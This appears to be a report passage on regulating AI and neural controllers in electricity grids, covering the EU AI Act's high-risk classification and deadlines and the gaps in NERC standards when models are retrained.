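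CIGRE's group finished its work in mid-2024. It surveyed 109 participants from 26 countries, 58 of them system operators, and questioned five operators and a vendor in more depth. The main recommendation in the summary is that everyone involved should understand how mature these tools are, what they require and what risks they bring. The brochure covers five uses: forecasting renewable output, assessing whether the grid would survive a disturbance, managing alarms, inspecting equipment from images, and relieving congested lines. It does not cover controllers that act on frequency by themselves. The survey dates from late 2022 and early 2023, so its findings on what operators use are probably out of date.

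A controller that regulates frequency acts too fast for a person to approve each action, so the operator has to decide beforehand whether to connect it and how much power it may command. Operators can disconnect it later if it behaves badly, but their control over it depends heavily on the evidence available before it starts.

### What the AI Act asks of a controller

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for purposes such as optimising performance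 or assisting users don't qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples of how it would classify AI systems on the grid:

| Use of AI on the electricity grid | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | High-risk |
| Warning the control centre of a likely outage | Not high-risk |
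| Forecasting demand | Not high-risk |
| Forecasting grid imbalances every 15 minutes, with human supervision | Not high-risk |

The list contains no controller that changes power on the grid by itself. The closest example, which the Commission considers high-risk, is a system that monitors road traffic and adjusts the traffic lights. A neural controller that adjusts a battery's power to stop a fall in frequency would probably also be high-risk, because its purpose is protective and its failure could cut off customers. A surrogate that speeds up planning studies probably wouldn't be, because its predictions go through engineers and other checks before they can affect the grid.

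Some of the distinctions in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are difficult to apply. Anomaly detection counts as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions, but another example excludes anomaly detection whose results a human operator checks. In the outage example, the Commission reasons that a false warning would not cause an outage. It doesn't discuss missed warnings, although a model that wrongly rates an unstable case as stable may be more dangerous than one that raises false alarms. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the interpretation. The draft also predates the July amendment, so the examples may change.

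Suppliers of high-risk systems ("providers" in the Act) must manage each system's risks and use training and test data that meet quality criteria. They must test the system against metrics and thresholds that they define in advance and that suit its purpose. They must also prepare technical documentation for the authorities, design the system so that people can oversee and stop it, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Providers of electricity systems in this category assess their own compliance.

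How useful these duties are depends on the metrics. A provider could have reported a pass for Cui and colleagues' unstable controllers by choosing their two-second training loss as the metric and setting a generous threshold. An authority could object that a two-second average is inappropriate for a controller that must keep the grid stable, but it would need its own expertise in power systems to notice the problem.

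Technical standards could eventually make the requirements more specific, but they weren't ready in time. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, from the law firm Cooley, gives this as the main reason for postponing the duties on electricity systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

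Under the amended law, a system already in service before the duties apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Cooley explains that this exemption applies by type and model. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one inverter with a neural controller before the duties apply, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, provided the design stays materially the same. It is an open question whether retraining a controller counts as a significant design change, which matters because new weights can change how the controller responds even if its architecture stays the same.

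### Do learned models need their own rules?

Planners already work with inverters whose control software is secret, so they are used to components they cannot inspect. Validation tests a model's behaviour, which suits a neural network as well as any other model. The new MOD-032-2 standard, which covers the data that planners collect, allows user-defined models as well as those in standard software libraries, so a learned surrogate could probably enter a planning study on the same terms as a manufacturer's model. The performance requirements that FERC ordered for inverter plants also apply to the plant's behaviour, whatever software runs it. On this view, separate rules for neural networks would add paperwork without making the grid safer.

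Frequent updates are the strongest reason to think that existing standards may not be enough for AI models. *AI in the Control Room*, from the training company HSI, points out that NERC's cyber-security standards did not anticipate systems that learn or change often, and asks who certifies such models. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* notes that one of those standards, CIP-010, requires utilities to control changes to the approved configuration of important computer systems, but a vendor can update an AI model and alter its behaviour without changing anything in the recorded configuration. Both companies sell services to utilities, so they have an interest in the problem, but the gap seems real. If the record lists program versions, for instance, a vendor could replace the model's weights without changing any listed version.

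MOD-026-2 partly closes this gap for power plants, because owners must report changes to a plant's model or its parameters. If the submitted model contains the neural controller's actual weights, retraining changes the parameters, so the planner should be told. If the owner submitted a conventional approximation instead, it may stay the same after retraining even though the controller no longer behaves like it. Requiring the submitted model to use the same weights as the installed controller would fix this. It would also let planners simulate the control law almost exactly, which they can rarely do with a manufacturer's proprietary software.

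The existing rules also do little to address grid conditions that no one has recorded, such as a connection weakened by a line trip. Planners can simulate that case, but neither MOD-033-3 nor MOD-026-2 requires a plant's controller to remain stable down to a stated grid strength. Conventional controllers have the same problem, so such a requirement need not be specific to neural networks.

*NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC submitted proposals to FERC in November 2026 on the large computing loads that data centres place on the grid. These are NERC's most recent proposals concerning AI, and they do not cover its use in controlling the grid.
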